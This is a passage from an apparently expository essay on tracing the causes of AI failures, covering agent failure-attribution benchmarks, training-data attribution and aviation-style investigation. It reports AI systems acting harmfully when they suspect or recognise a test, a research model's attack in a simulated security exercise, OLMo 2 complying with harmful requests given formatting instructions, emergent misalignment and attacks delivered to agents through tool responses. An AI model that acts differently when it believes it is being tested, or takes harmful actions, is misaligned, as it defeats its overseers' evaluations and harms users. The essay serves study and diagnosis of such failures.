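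The error can go in either direction. Some models behave better when they suspect a test, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites research in which Gemini models recognised that a test was designed to detect a particular harmful act and performed it for that reason. Simulations are especially awkward for studying Mythos 5 because, in every harmful run of Anthropic's simulated security exercise, the model described at least part of its surroundings as fake, which in this case was correct.

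Finally, an edit can change more or less than the investigator intended. Deleting a sentence about goals does little if another sentence implies the same thing. Inserting a warning also makes the text longer and interrupts what the model was doing. Investigators can measure such side effects by making a neutral edit of the same kind, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. Anthropic did this with the research model that had stopped its attack, by writing the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning for it. The model backed off in 100% of runs when Anthropic wrote that the company was real, and in none when it wrote that the internet was simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so 14% is the fair baseline for the other two openings.

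## How machine-learning debugging locates a fault

Engineers who debug an AI system mainly want it working again and seldom need to know how much each cause contributed. Still, several of their routine steps are partial forms of detection or attribution.

### The usual steps

An engineer normally starts by reproducing the failure, because it is hard to test a repair for a failure that won't recur. The next step is often bisection, in which each test halves the range of past versions that could have introduced the fault. Suppose the bank's assistant worked in release 1 and fails in release 65. The engineer tests release 33, then release 49 if 33 works or release 17 if it fails. Six tests are enough to narrow the 64 changes down to one.

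Bisection suits ordinary software, which usually either passes a test or fails it. A fault in an AI assistant might only raise the share of conversations with wrong answers from 1% to 2%, so each of the six tests takes thousands of conversations and may still give the wrong result. If each test is right 90% of the time, the search finds the right release only about 53% of the time.

Bisection also assumes that a single change caused the fault. In the earlier example of the bank's two changes, 10% of conversations failed with neither change, 12% with only the new instructions, 16% with only the new search tool and 21% with both. The search tool seems to have added 9 percentage points if the instructions came first, but only 6 if the tool came first.

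Engineers also split errors by subgroup. If the assistant's failure rate has risen from 2% to 3%, they may find that it is still 2% in English but 12% in Spanish, which accounts for a tenth of conversations. That rules out any cause that affects both languages equally. They check the data pipeline too, where they might find that a supplier has started sending amounts in cents instead of euros. If the fault is harming customers, engineers may skip these checks and roll back to the last version that worked.

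| Step | What it detects | What it attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the failure | That the failure can recur | Nothing yet |
| Searching versions by halves | Which versions fail | The failure to one release, if only one matters |
| Splitting errors by subgroup | Where failures have risen | Nothing directly, but it rules out some causes |
| Checking the data pipeline | That the inputs have changed | Nothing until someone undoes the change |
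| Rolling back | Whether the failure rate falls | The failure to a whole release, which may contain dozens of changes |

An engineer who checks enough subgroups will find one where performance seems to have fallen, purely by chance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a statistical procedure that guards against this by first testing whether performance has fallen unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup, and only then testing which variables could explain the fall. The IPCC's guidance recommends the same order for studying changes in the climate.

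### Dividing a fall in performance

Suppose the bank also has a model that predicts which borrowers will miss a payment, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. More young people are now borrowing, so the model's inputs have shifted. A recession has also made borrowers of every age more likely to miss payments, so the relation between inputs and outcomes has shifted. Standard tests can detect that the data have shifted, but the bank wants to know how much of the 10-point fall each shift explains.

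Suppose accuracy fell by 10 points, but would have fallen by 4 if only the inputs had shifted and by 3 if only the relation between inputs and correct outputs had. The remaining 3 points come from the combination of the two shifts. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) divided changes in data among their causes using the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to changes in a model's performance.

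The Shapley value imagines the causes arriving one at a time and averages each cause's contribution over every possible order:

share of cause d = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and d) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of causes, S is a set of causes that doesn't include d, |S| is the number of causes in it, and v(S) is the fall in accuracy when only the causes in S have shifted. The sum runs over every such set. With two causes, each order gets a weight of one half:

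inputs = ½ × 4 + ½ × (10 − 3) = 5.5

relation = ½ × 3 + ½ × (10 − 4) = 4.5

The shares add up to 10 because the method splits the 3 points caused by the combination equally between the two shifts. This equal split is a convention, and the shares don't predict how many points a repair would recover. Undoing the shift in inputs alone would recover 7 points, and undoing the shift in the relation alone would recover 6.

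The bank has no month in which only the inputs shifted, so it has to estimate the 4 points. Zhang, Singh and colleagues do this by reweighting old records. If young people made up a fifth of borrowers before and two fifths now, each old record of a young borrower counts double. When there are many variables, they get the weights from a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones.

Reweighting fails if some new borrowers are unlike anyone in the old records. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) avoids this by measuring the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes only on the kinds of borrower found in both periods. It attributes the rest of the fall in performance to changes in the inputs.

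Zhang, Singh and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. To create a known difference between the regions, they removed many older patients from the data for hospitals in the American Midwest, then trained the model on that data and tested it in the South. The model's error, measured by the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.0366 higher in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data shrank the gap in error by 36.6%, so the method had identified a useful repair, although the share it attributed to age did not exactly predict the benefit.

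### What the shares assume

To calculate the shares, an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show why with a model that predicts y as a fixed multiple of x. In one version of their example, x causes y and the average of x rises. In the other, y causes x and the average of y rises. If the model's multiple is one half and the average rises from 0 to 2, the average squared error grows by 1 in both versions. But x accounts for all of the growth in the first version, and y accounts for all of it in the second. Data alone generally can't show which version is true, so someone has to supply the direction of causation from knowledge of the subject.

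Even with a correct graph, attribution can depend on the order in which the causes occurred. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* that sometimes only one order is possible, and the Shapley value then averages over orders that could never happen. If the bank's borrowers changed first and the relation second, the ordered shares would be 4 for the borrowers and 6 for the relation, so the inputs would no longer be the larger cause.

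Ordered shares also take much less computation. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares the number of estimates each method needs. For ten causes, the Shapley value needs 1,024 estimates and a fixed order needs nine.

Zhou and colleagues at Amazon compared the Shapley method with a simpler one that splits revenue into its arithmetical parts, such as page views, the share of views that lead to a sale (the sales rate), and price. For one seller, the two methods swapped the contributions of page views and the sales rate. In simulations with a correct graph, the Shapley method ranked the causes correctly but got the sizes of their contributions wrong. It became unreliable with a wrong graph or only 30 observations. The simpler method failed when one cause influenced another, for example when a higher price reduced the number of units sold. Zhou and colleagues have since built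 a combined method, which gave more accurate attributions in their simulations.

Other recent methods are designed to rely less on a graph. *ShapShift* (2026) divides a change in a model's predictions among subgroups, which it finds with a decision tree. The bank can then learn that most of the change comes from, say, young borrowers with short credit histories, but not why that group changed.

*Model-Driven Root Cause Analysis for Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports 81,000 runs, covering 300 combinations of settings on each of 270 datasets. The researchers trained a second model to predict each run's accuracy, and it explained 90% of the variation. When runs went badly, the main factor was usually a severe imbalance between categories in the data, and the settings mattered less. The researchers argue that such accurate predictions ensure genuine attributions. That seems too strong, since the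 wildfire models predicted about equally well and still disagreed about causes. The evidence is better for the settings, which the researchers varied themselves, than for the properties of the datasets, which they only observed.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

An ordinary program often stops at the faulty line with an error message. But as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, an AI agent can make a bad decision at step 7 and carry on, and the damage appears much later. Researchers therefore try to find the responsible step automatically, and also the responsible agent when several work together.

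*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 failed attempts by 127 teams of agents to answer practical questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, and people built the other, Magentic-One, whose runs can last 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the agent and step responsible for each failure. They looked for the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

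The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. When it read a whole log at once, it identified the right agent 53.5% of the time. It was better at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time, but it still did so in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for choosing a step at random.

The table shows how often later methods have found the right step, in percent.

| Method | Teams built by algorithm | Magentic-One |
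|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, step by step, without the correct answer (2025) | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step (2026) | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| ReCast (2026) | 45.4 | 33.3 |
| EMFA (2026) | 50.0 | 32.8 |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, a method that traces which steps used information from which earlier ones, picks at most four steps that may be at fault, and asks a language model which correction would have made the run succeed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network to recognise the responsible step from the internal activity of a language model reading the log. The two methods perform about equally on Magentic-One, differing by less than one run out of 58.

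Early mistakes are especially hard to find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that for Magentic-One, automated methods found the faulty step in 52% of cases when it came late in the run but only 8% when it came early. A method that looks for visible trouble will tend to pick a later symptom instead of the mistake that caused it.

The tools are better at finding which agent fails most often across many runs than at diagnosing a single run. All three methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, even if the methods were often wrong about single runs.

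Accuracy is much higher on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark built by replaying recorded runs and planting one error in each. Jin and colleagues found the planted step in 91.4% of cases after training on part of the benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Luna found it in 63.6% without such training. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already find nearly all the errors in them. A run with one planted error has a single right answer, which a natural failure may not have.

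### Whether one step is decisive

Taken literally, the definition behind Who&When makes almost any early mistake decisive. To test whether a mistake was decisive, the experts imagined correcting it and then adjusting all the later steps so that they were correct too, and a run with no later mistakes will usually succeed. *AgentRx* (2026) gives an example in which the benchmark labels step 3, where an agent couldn't open some documents, as the decisive mistake, even though the agent recovered and the run failed for a different reason.

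In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that most failures have a single decisive step. They asked three experts to independently mark every step that had contributed to each of 289 failures. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that started by writing code.

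The example shows that a step is decisive only in comparison with some alternative, and the experts had different alternatives in mind. Heatwave studies differ in the same way when one uses the climate of 1976 for comparison and another uses the pre-industrial climate. Some of the experts' marks may also be mistakes, and disagreement between experts doesn't prove that a question has no answer.

In and colleagues also argue that the low scores on earlier benchmarks are due more to the benchmarks than to the models. They ranked steps by how many experts had marked them and scored models on how well they reproduced the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on Magentic-One and 0.79 on the automatically built teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. This scoring gives partial credit, so the numbers aren't comparable with the 14.2% above, but they show that models find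 many of the steps people consider important.

Several errors can also combine so that no single correction prevents the failure. *DCFA* (2026) then defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. Suppose a run always fails, but correcting error A lowers the chance of failure to 90%, correcting error B lowers it to 70%, and correcting both lowers it to 5%. B is then the decisive error, but a report that names only B omits that correcting A as well would lower the chance of failure from 70% to 5%. The Shapley value would credit 37.5 points of the 95-point improvement to A and 57.5 to B.

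Cases where independent failures meet at a single step seem to be common. In the tests described in *AgentEval* (2026), 28% of attributions were wrong, and 41% of those errors, or about one in nine of all attributions, arose in such cases. Accident investigators have long criticised the search for a single root cause for similar reasons.

### Reading a run and rerunning it

Most of these methods use only the record of a run. Even EMFA checks its suspected causes by having a language model judge what would have happened otherwise. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading the record is not enough to distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want researchers to confirm each suspected cause with a replay that changes only that part of the agent's history.

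They illustrate the danger with a set of 24,000 test runs in which attackers tried to make agents do something unsafe. Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% reached the agent through the response of an online service. This doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of all the classified tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for attacks through service responses as for attacks through local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between the two routes.

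Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that a restored state can differ from the original without anyone noticing. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, so an engineer who compared them only with each other would have missed the fault. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20%. The saved files had left out the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed every difference. The test involved no language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change an agent's behaviour.

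Some developers already test their diagnoses by rerunning the system. *DoVer* (2025) treats each suspected cause as a hypothesis, edits the run at that point and lets it continue. This requires a system that can save and restore its state, which takes considerable engineering work to add. *CARE* (2026), which describes customer-service agents in commercial use, replays confirmed failures where possible while varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If the replays can't isolate a cause, the failure keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". The label matters because *CARE* feeds its diagnoses back into training, and a wrong one could teach the model to work around a broken tool. Tracing a fault to particular training examples takes different methods.

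### AI tools for diagnosing incidents

Engineers increasingly ask an AI model to take the first look at an incident. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a talk to reliability engineers, Budichenko says that 62% of organisations have started to introduce such tools. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a typical success. An engineer heard at 10 p.m. that about 44 automated tests had stopped running and asked Claude to investigate. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a new feature that morning.

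Failures are easiest to diagnose when they are sudden and coincide with a change whose date is known. Alex Palcuie, who keeps Anthropic's systems running, described harder cases at a conference in London in March 2026. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026) describes Claude as superhuman at searching logs but still struggling to tell causation from correlation. According to daily.dev, which summarises technology news, Claude mistook a broken cache for a shortage of capacity. The cache stores work that a server has already done on a conversation. When it breaks, the server repeats that work and its load rises, much as it would if more customers had arrived.

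In climate terms, higher customer demand and a broken cache have the same fingerprint if the investigator looks only at load. The number of customer requests would separate them, because it rises with real demand but stays flat when the cache breaks. Palcuie also found that Claude's incident reports were readable but missed the deeper causes, and that Claude lacked the knowledge staff build up about an old system. Models have improved considerably since March, so these errors may now be less common.

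The software engineer Boris Tane wants AI agents to handle incidents on their own and call a person only when they encounter something new. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases. He worries about complex incidents in which the agents try to repair the system but make it worse, leaving people to understand both the original fault and the agents' actions. Each attempted repair also makes attribution harder because it adds another change at nearly the same time as the others. A company could reduce this problem by letting agents investigate freely but requiring them to ask before they change anything.

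### When the fix works

Debugging usually stops when a fix works, but a working fix can be weak evidence about the cause. If a broken cache overloads the servers, buying more servers can end the failure and make a lack of capacity look like the cause. If reversing only the suspected change ends the failure, that is much better evidence, because it shows that the failure depended on that change.

Even then, the engineer doesn't learn how much each cause contributed. If the bank withdraws its new search tool, the assistant's failure rate falls from 21% to 12%, and an engineer with other work waiting may reasonably close the case. A climate scientist would go on to test whether chance could explain the difference between the remaining 12% and the normal 10%. With enough conversations, the scientist could rule out chance, and the bank would discover that its new instructions were also causing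 failures.

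## Tracing a behaviour back to training

If a fault comes from a model's training, restoring earlier instructions won't remove it. The investigator has to find out which examples or rewards taught the model the behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation into a mostly harmless habit, with enough figures to show how much this kind of work can establish.

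### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and that of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI doesn't say how many other words it checked, or how much the frequency of a rare word normally changes from one model to the next, so the rise could have been an ordinary difference between models that someone happened to notice. Better evidence came a few months later, when mentions rose even more with GPT-5.4. By then OpenAI had the words on its list, so it could not have picked them to fit the new data.

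Users could select a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. But either Nerdy's instructions or the training for that personality would produce the same concentration.

OpenAI therefore examined the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a task, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, and even with 21, chance would produce a split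 this uneven only about 3% of the time.

This comparison holds the task constant but not the rest of the answer. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again, but it doesn't mention doing this.

The word could have spread either way. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that training can amplify a trait that merely accompanies high-scoring answers. They derive a formula that biologists already use for natural selection, the Price equation. For a word that is either present or absent, it reduces to

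change in share = p(w − 1)

Here p is the share of answers that contain the word, and w is the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of those answers. If 0.1% of answers mention goblins and each step makes those answers 5% more likely, the share passes 1% within 50 steps.

Soubki and colleagues also trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with someone's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

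OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. It tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions, although the reward applied only to Nerdy answers. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy answers to the others.

Reused outputs could have spread the behaviour further. Some answers that models write during reinforcement learning later become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

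Some other part of the training that encouraged goblins in all answers could also have caused the parallel rise. A training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

### How many goblins the reward explains

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so Nerdy had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). At the others' rate, Nerdy would have contributed less than 1% of the current total, and total mentions would have been about 66% lower.

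The 66% can be treated as the effect of the reward only if the other responses show what ChatGPT would have been like without it. If OpenAI is right that the habit spread, the reward had raised mentions in those responses too, so they can't serve as a baseline. The invented rates below match OpenAI's percentages and assume that the reward made mentions five times as common everywhere.

| Mentions per 100,000 responses | Nerdy | All other responses | ChatGPT overall |
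|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reward | 780 | 10 | 29 |
| With the reward | 3,900 | 50 | 146 |

In this example, the reward caused 117 of the 146 mentions, or 80%. Lowering Nerdy's rate to the others' removes only 96. That calculation leaves out 39 mentions the reward caused in other responses, and it wrongly includes 18 that Nerdy would have had anyway because of its instructions and the users who chose it.

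The 66% figure is therefore too low if the reward raised mentions to more than about 2.9 times their earlier level. Mentions probably did rise that much, since they had reached 2.75 times that level after GPT-5.1 and rose again with GPT-5.4. If the second rise added at least as many mentions as the first, the total reached at least 4.5 times the earlier level. The reward's share would then be at least 78%, provided that it caused both rises.

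A regression on release patterns could be even more misleading. Nerdy's rate is 78 times the others' in both rows of the table, so an investigator who compared the groups' percentage changes would conclude that the reward had no effect.

The 66% is a reasonable forecast of what would happen if OpenAI withdrew the personality and its users then got ordinary answers. OpenAI withdrew it in mid-March 2026 and reports that mentions fell as a result, but gives no figure.

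GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet goblins became more common again, so Nerdy's instructions were not necessary for the habit. The rise also fits the theory that reused answers passed the habit on, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause. But a new model differs from the old one in many ways, and OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's training also included the Nerdy reward. We therefore can't tell from the rise how much the reward, the reused answers or something else contributed.

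OpenAI's repairs won't show this either. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, nobody will know which repair was responsible. OpenAI also added an instruction to GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids any mention of creatures, including pigeons, unless they are clearly relevant. Any later count of goblins in Codex's output would therefore reflect the instruction as well as the training.

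### Influence functions

OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", but flattery has no such keyword. Training-data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output. The best-known methods use influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if it had never seen one example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

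influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output under investigation. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss would change with each of the model's weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z probably made z′ more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse reduces the contribution of directions with sharp curvature, where the other examples limit how far z can move the weights. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much the loss on z′ would rise if the model were trained without z.

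A simple example is a model that always predicts the average of its 100 training numbers, which is 5. One of the numbers is 9, and the investigator wants to know how much it helped the model predict a new value of 8. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients are 5 − 9 = −4 and 5 − 8 = −3, and H is 1. The influence is 12, and dividing it by 100 gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.12 if the 9 is removed. Actually removing it lowers the average to 4.96 and raises the loss by 0.122.

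The estimate gets worse for large groups. If 30 of the numbers are 9s, adding up their influences predicts that removing them all will raise the loss by 3.6, but it actually rises by 6.6. Investigators usually care about groups, because no single example is likely to cause a behaviour in a large model.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries. Engineers therefore use approximations. GradSim leaves out H and compares gradients directly, TrackStar estimates H from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer.

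Sindlinger and colleagues tested all three methods on GPT-2-type models. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical feature, retrained the model, and kept the test questions that the retrained model could no longer answer. They checked whether the methods ranked the removed sentences among the ten most influential. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the feature. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best method reached 30%, while an ordinary text search found them perfectly.

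For facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, the best result was 35%. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts its data supported. It lost only 261 of them when the researchers deleted the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and retrained it. Deleting the obvious source of a fact may have no effect if the model can infer or guess the answer from other text.

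### Retraining as the standard

Researchers judge these methods by comparing their predictions with the results of retraining. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 retrained copies of GPT-2, each with half the training data, and checks whether a method predicts which copies do worse on a given text. Measuring the effects of single examples takes far more training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 to measure the effects of 50 examples on a small GPT-2, because it repeated each run with 50 random seeds. One existing method's scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with the measured effects.

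At least one harmful behaviour has passed this test on a larger model. OLMo 2 7B is an open model from the research institute Ai2. During preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, it began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused when they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the company Goodfire compared the model's internal activity for compliant and refusing answers, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer was the harmful one.

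Goodfire removed the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs and repeated the preference training, which reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-ranked pairs instead reduced them by 78%. Twenty AI models had written the answers in the data, and leaving out the four worst models reduced harmful responses by 84%. Once Goodfire had built its detector, ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model read all the data.

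Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success with the newer OLMo 3 7B. They studied seven behaviours, including using bold type, leaning liberal and telling users their feelings are valid. For most of them, removing the 10% of examples that a method ranked highest worked no better than removing 10% at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents called someone's feelings or concerns valid, yet removing 10% didn't make the model say this any less often. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training examples didn't reduce the model's use of bold either.

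The same methods worked when the researchers planted the cause themselves. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and it gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects as well. They then removed 6,000 examples and retrained the model.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Share that was risky advice | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
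| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Trained detector of internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0.0% |

The Goodfire result need not conflict with the failures on OLMo 3, because Goodfire studied a failure to refuse, and refusal was the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced all the other behaviours to some degree, but it didn't increase refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned the other behaviours earlier, as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. They used a form of training that takes less compute, on about 1% of the data, so the full process might give different results.

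Without retraining, a match between training data and behaviour is only a correlation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the internal features behind this kind of broad misbehaviour to web pages about villains and domination. This makes the pages a plausible cause, but it doesn't show that a model trained without them would behave better.

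*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. If only the developer has access to the data, it should therefore name its method before seeing the results.

### Why rewards are harder to trace

When a model recites a poem, an investigator can search the training data for the poem. A behaviour learned from rewards has no such source text, because the model wrote the answers itself during training, and the developer may not have kept them. The investigator also needs the scores, because the same answer makes a behaviour more common if it scored well and less common if it scored badly. The behaviour may also come from thousands of answers that each scored only slightly better than the answers they were compared with.

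In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause by training a small model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from ten examples and then with a bonus during reinforcement learning. In three paired runs, removing the answers that had earned the bonus and retraining lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other answers did not change the rate.

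Gradient-based methods could not reliably find those answers in a closely matched experiment. They picked out the right training steps more than four times as often as chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well. Both approaches mainly found the steps in which the model learned anything at all. When Nautiyal looked at individual answers, the results varied between runs. The training logs contained no text, so he had to study newly generated answers instead of the originals.

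An alternative is to record how rewards relate to behaviours during training. Soubki and colleagues' equation could be used for this, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. With either method, someone has to choose which traits to measure, and few people would have thought to measure references to goblins before November 2025.

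### After an incident

Developers rarely retrain a large model to diagnose an incident, mainly because of the cost. They may also be unable to recreate the old training data, and a single new run may not settle the question. The behaviour Nautiyal planted appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests across three training runs with identical settings, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With that much variation between unpaired runs, detecting a drop of 30 points would take about 16 runs with the suspected data and 16 without.

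Repeating only the last stage of training takes much less computation. Goodfire did this from a saved copy of OLMo 2. OpenAI could similarly run the personality training with and without the Nerdy reward, then fine-tune each version with and without the reused goblin answers. Running each of the four combinations several times would separate the two effects, as with the bank's four groups of customers. Outsiders could do this work on OLMo because Ai2 publishes the data, intermediate versions and training recipes (Ai2, 2026). METR's proposal that developers remove suspected training data after serious incidents would require access of this kind.

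Outsiders studying a closed model can only experiment on a substitute. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the goblin habit in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to mention goblins under one of 15 sets of instructions and then tested it under the others. The habit spread widely to the other instructions after training under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly did not spread after training under some more unusual instructions.

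Across four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, a habit tended to stay confined to the instructions it was trained under if those instructions had made the model's internal activity very different from normal. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. If a model had already learned to mention goblins without special instructions, training it later to mention them under a particular personality spread the habit almost everywhere. The gap between the mention rate under the training instructions and the rate elsewhere shrank from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8.

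These experiments make OpenAI's explanation more plausible, because they show that a habit a model learned in one personality can appear outside it. They can't show how many of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from the Nerdy reward, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with examples that always contained the word, whereas OpenAI's reward only favoured some answers over others. But their theory predicts that, before the personality training, the Nerdy instructions changed the model's internal activity relatively little. OpenAI could check this without retraining anything, as long as it has kept the model from that stage.

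## How accident investigators look for causes

Accident investigators have long studied failures that happen once and involve people and organisations, which nobody can rerun or retrain like a model. Aviation has the most developed procedure, and American investigators have already used much the same one on self-driving cars.

### Investigation without blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. The ban on blame is partly practical, because pilots and engineers who expect punishment have a reason to hide what they did.

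The country where an aviation accident happens normally leads the investigation, through an authority independent of the airlines and the regulator. The regulator may have approved the part that broke, so it can't investigate impartially. Investigators have a right to the wreckage, the flight recorders and the air traffic control records. METR and Redwood Research had no comparable right to evidence when they investigated OpenAI's agents.

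Investigators first photograph and map the wreckage before anyone moves it. They recover the recorders, interview witnesses and divide into groups that specialize in areas such as engines, weather or human performance. Each group establishes facts before anyone argues about causes. Investigators then test explanations against the recordings, often with simulations or trials on similar equipment. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within a year if possible. The final report keeps the facts separate from the analysis, so a reader can accept the facts but dispute the analysis. It ends with findings, causes or contributing factors, and recommendations.

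In the United States, this is the job of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates some road crashes. Companies involved in an accident can join the investigation as parties, because they understand their own equipment best. The NTSB made Ford and the San Antonio police parties to its inquiry into a 2024 crash. Parties help gather facts, but the Board writes the analysis and discusses the final report at a public meeting. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

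The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its recommendations. When it wrote to the federal road-safety regulator about a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, it could only ask for a reply within 90 days (NTSB, 2019).

### Three models of how accidents happen

The psychologist James Reason described an organisation's defences as stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes open when a person makes a mistake on the spot. Others, such as those left by a bad staffing decision, may have been there for years.

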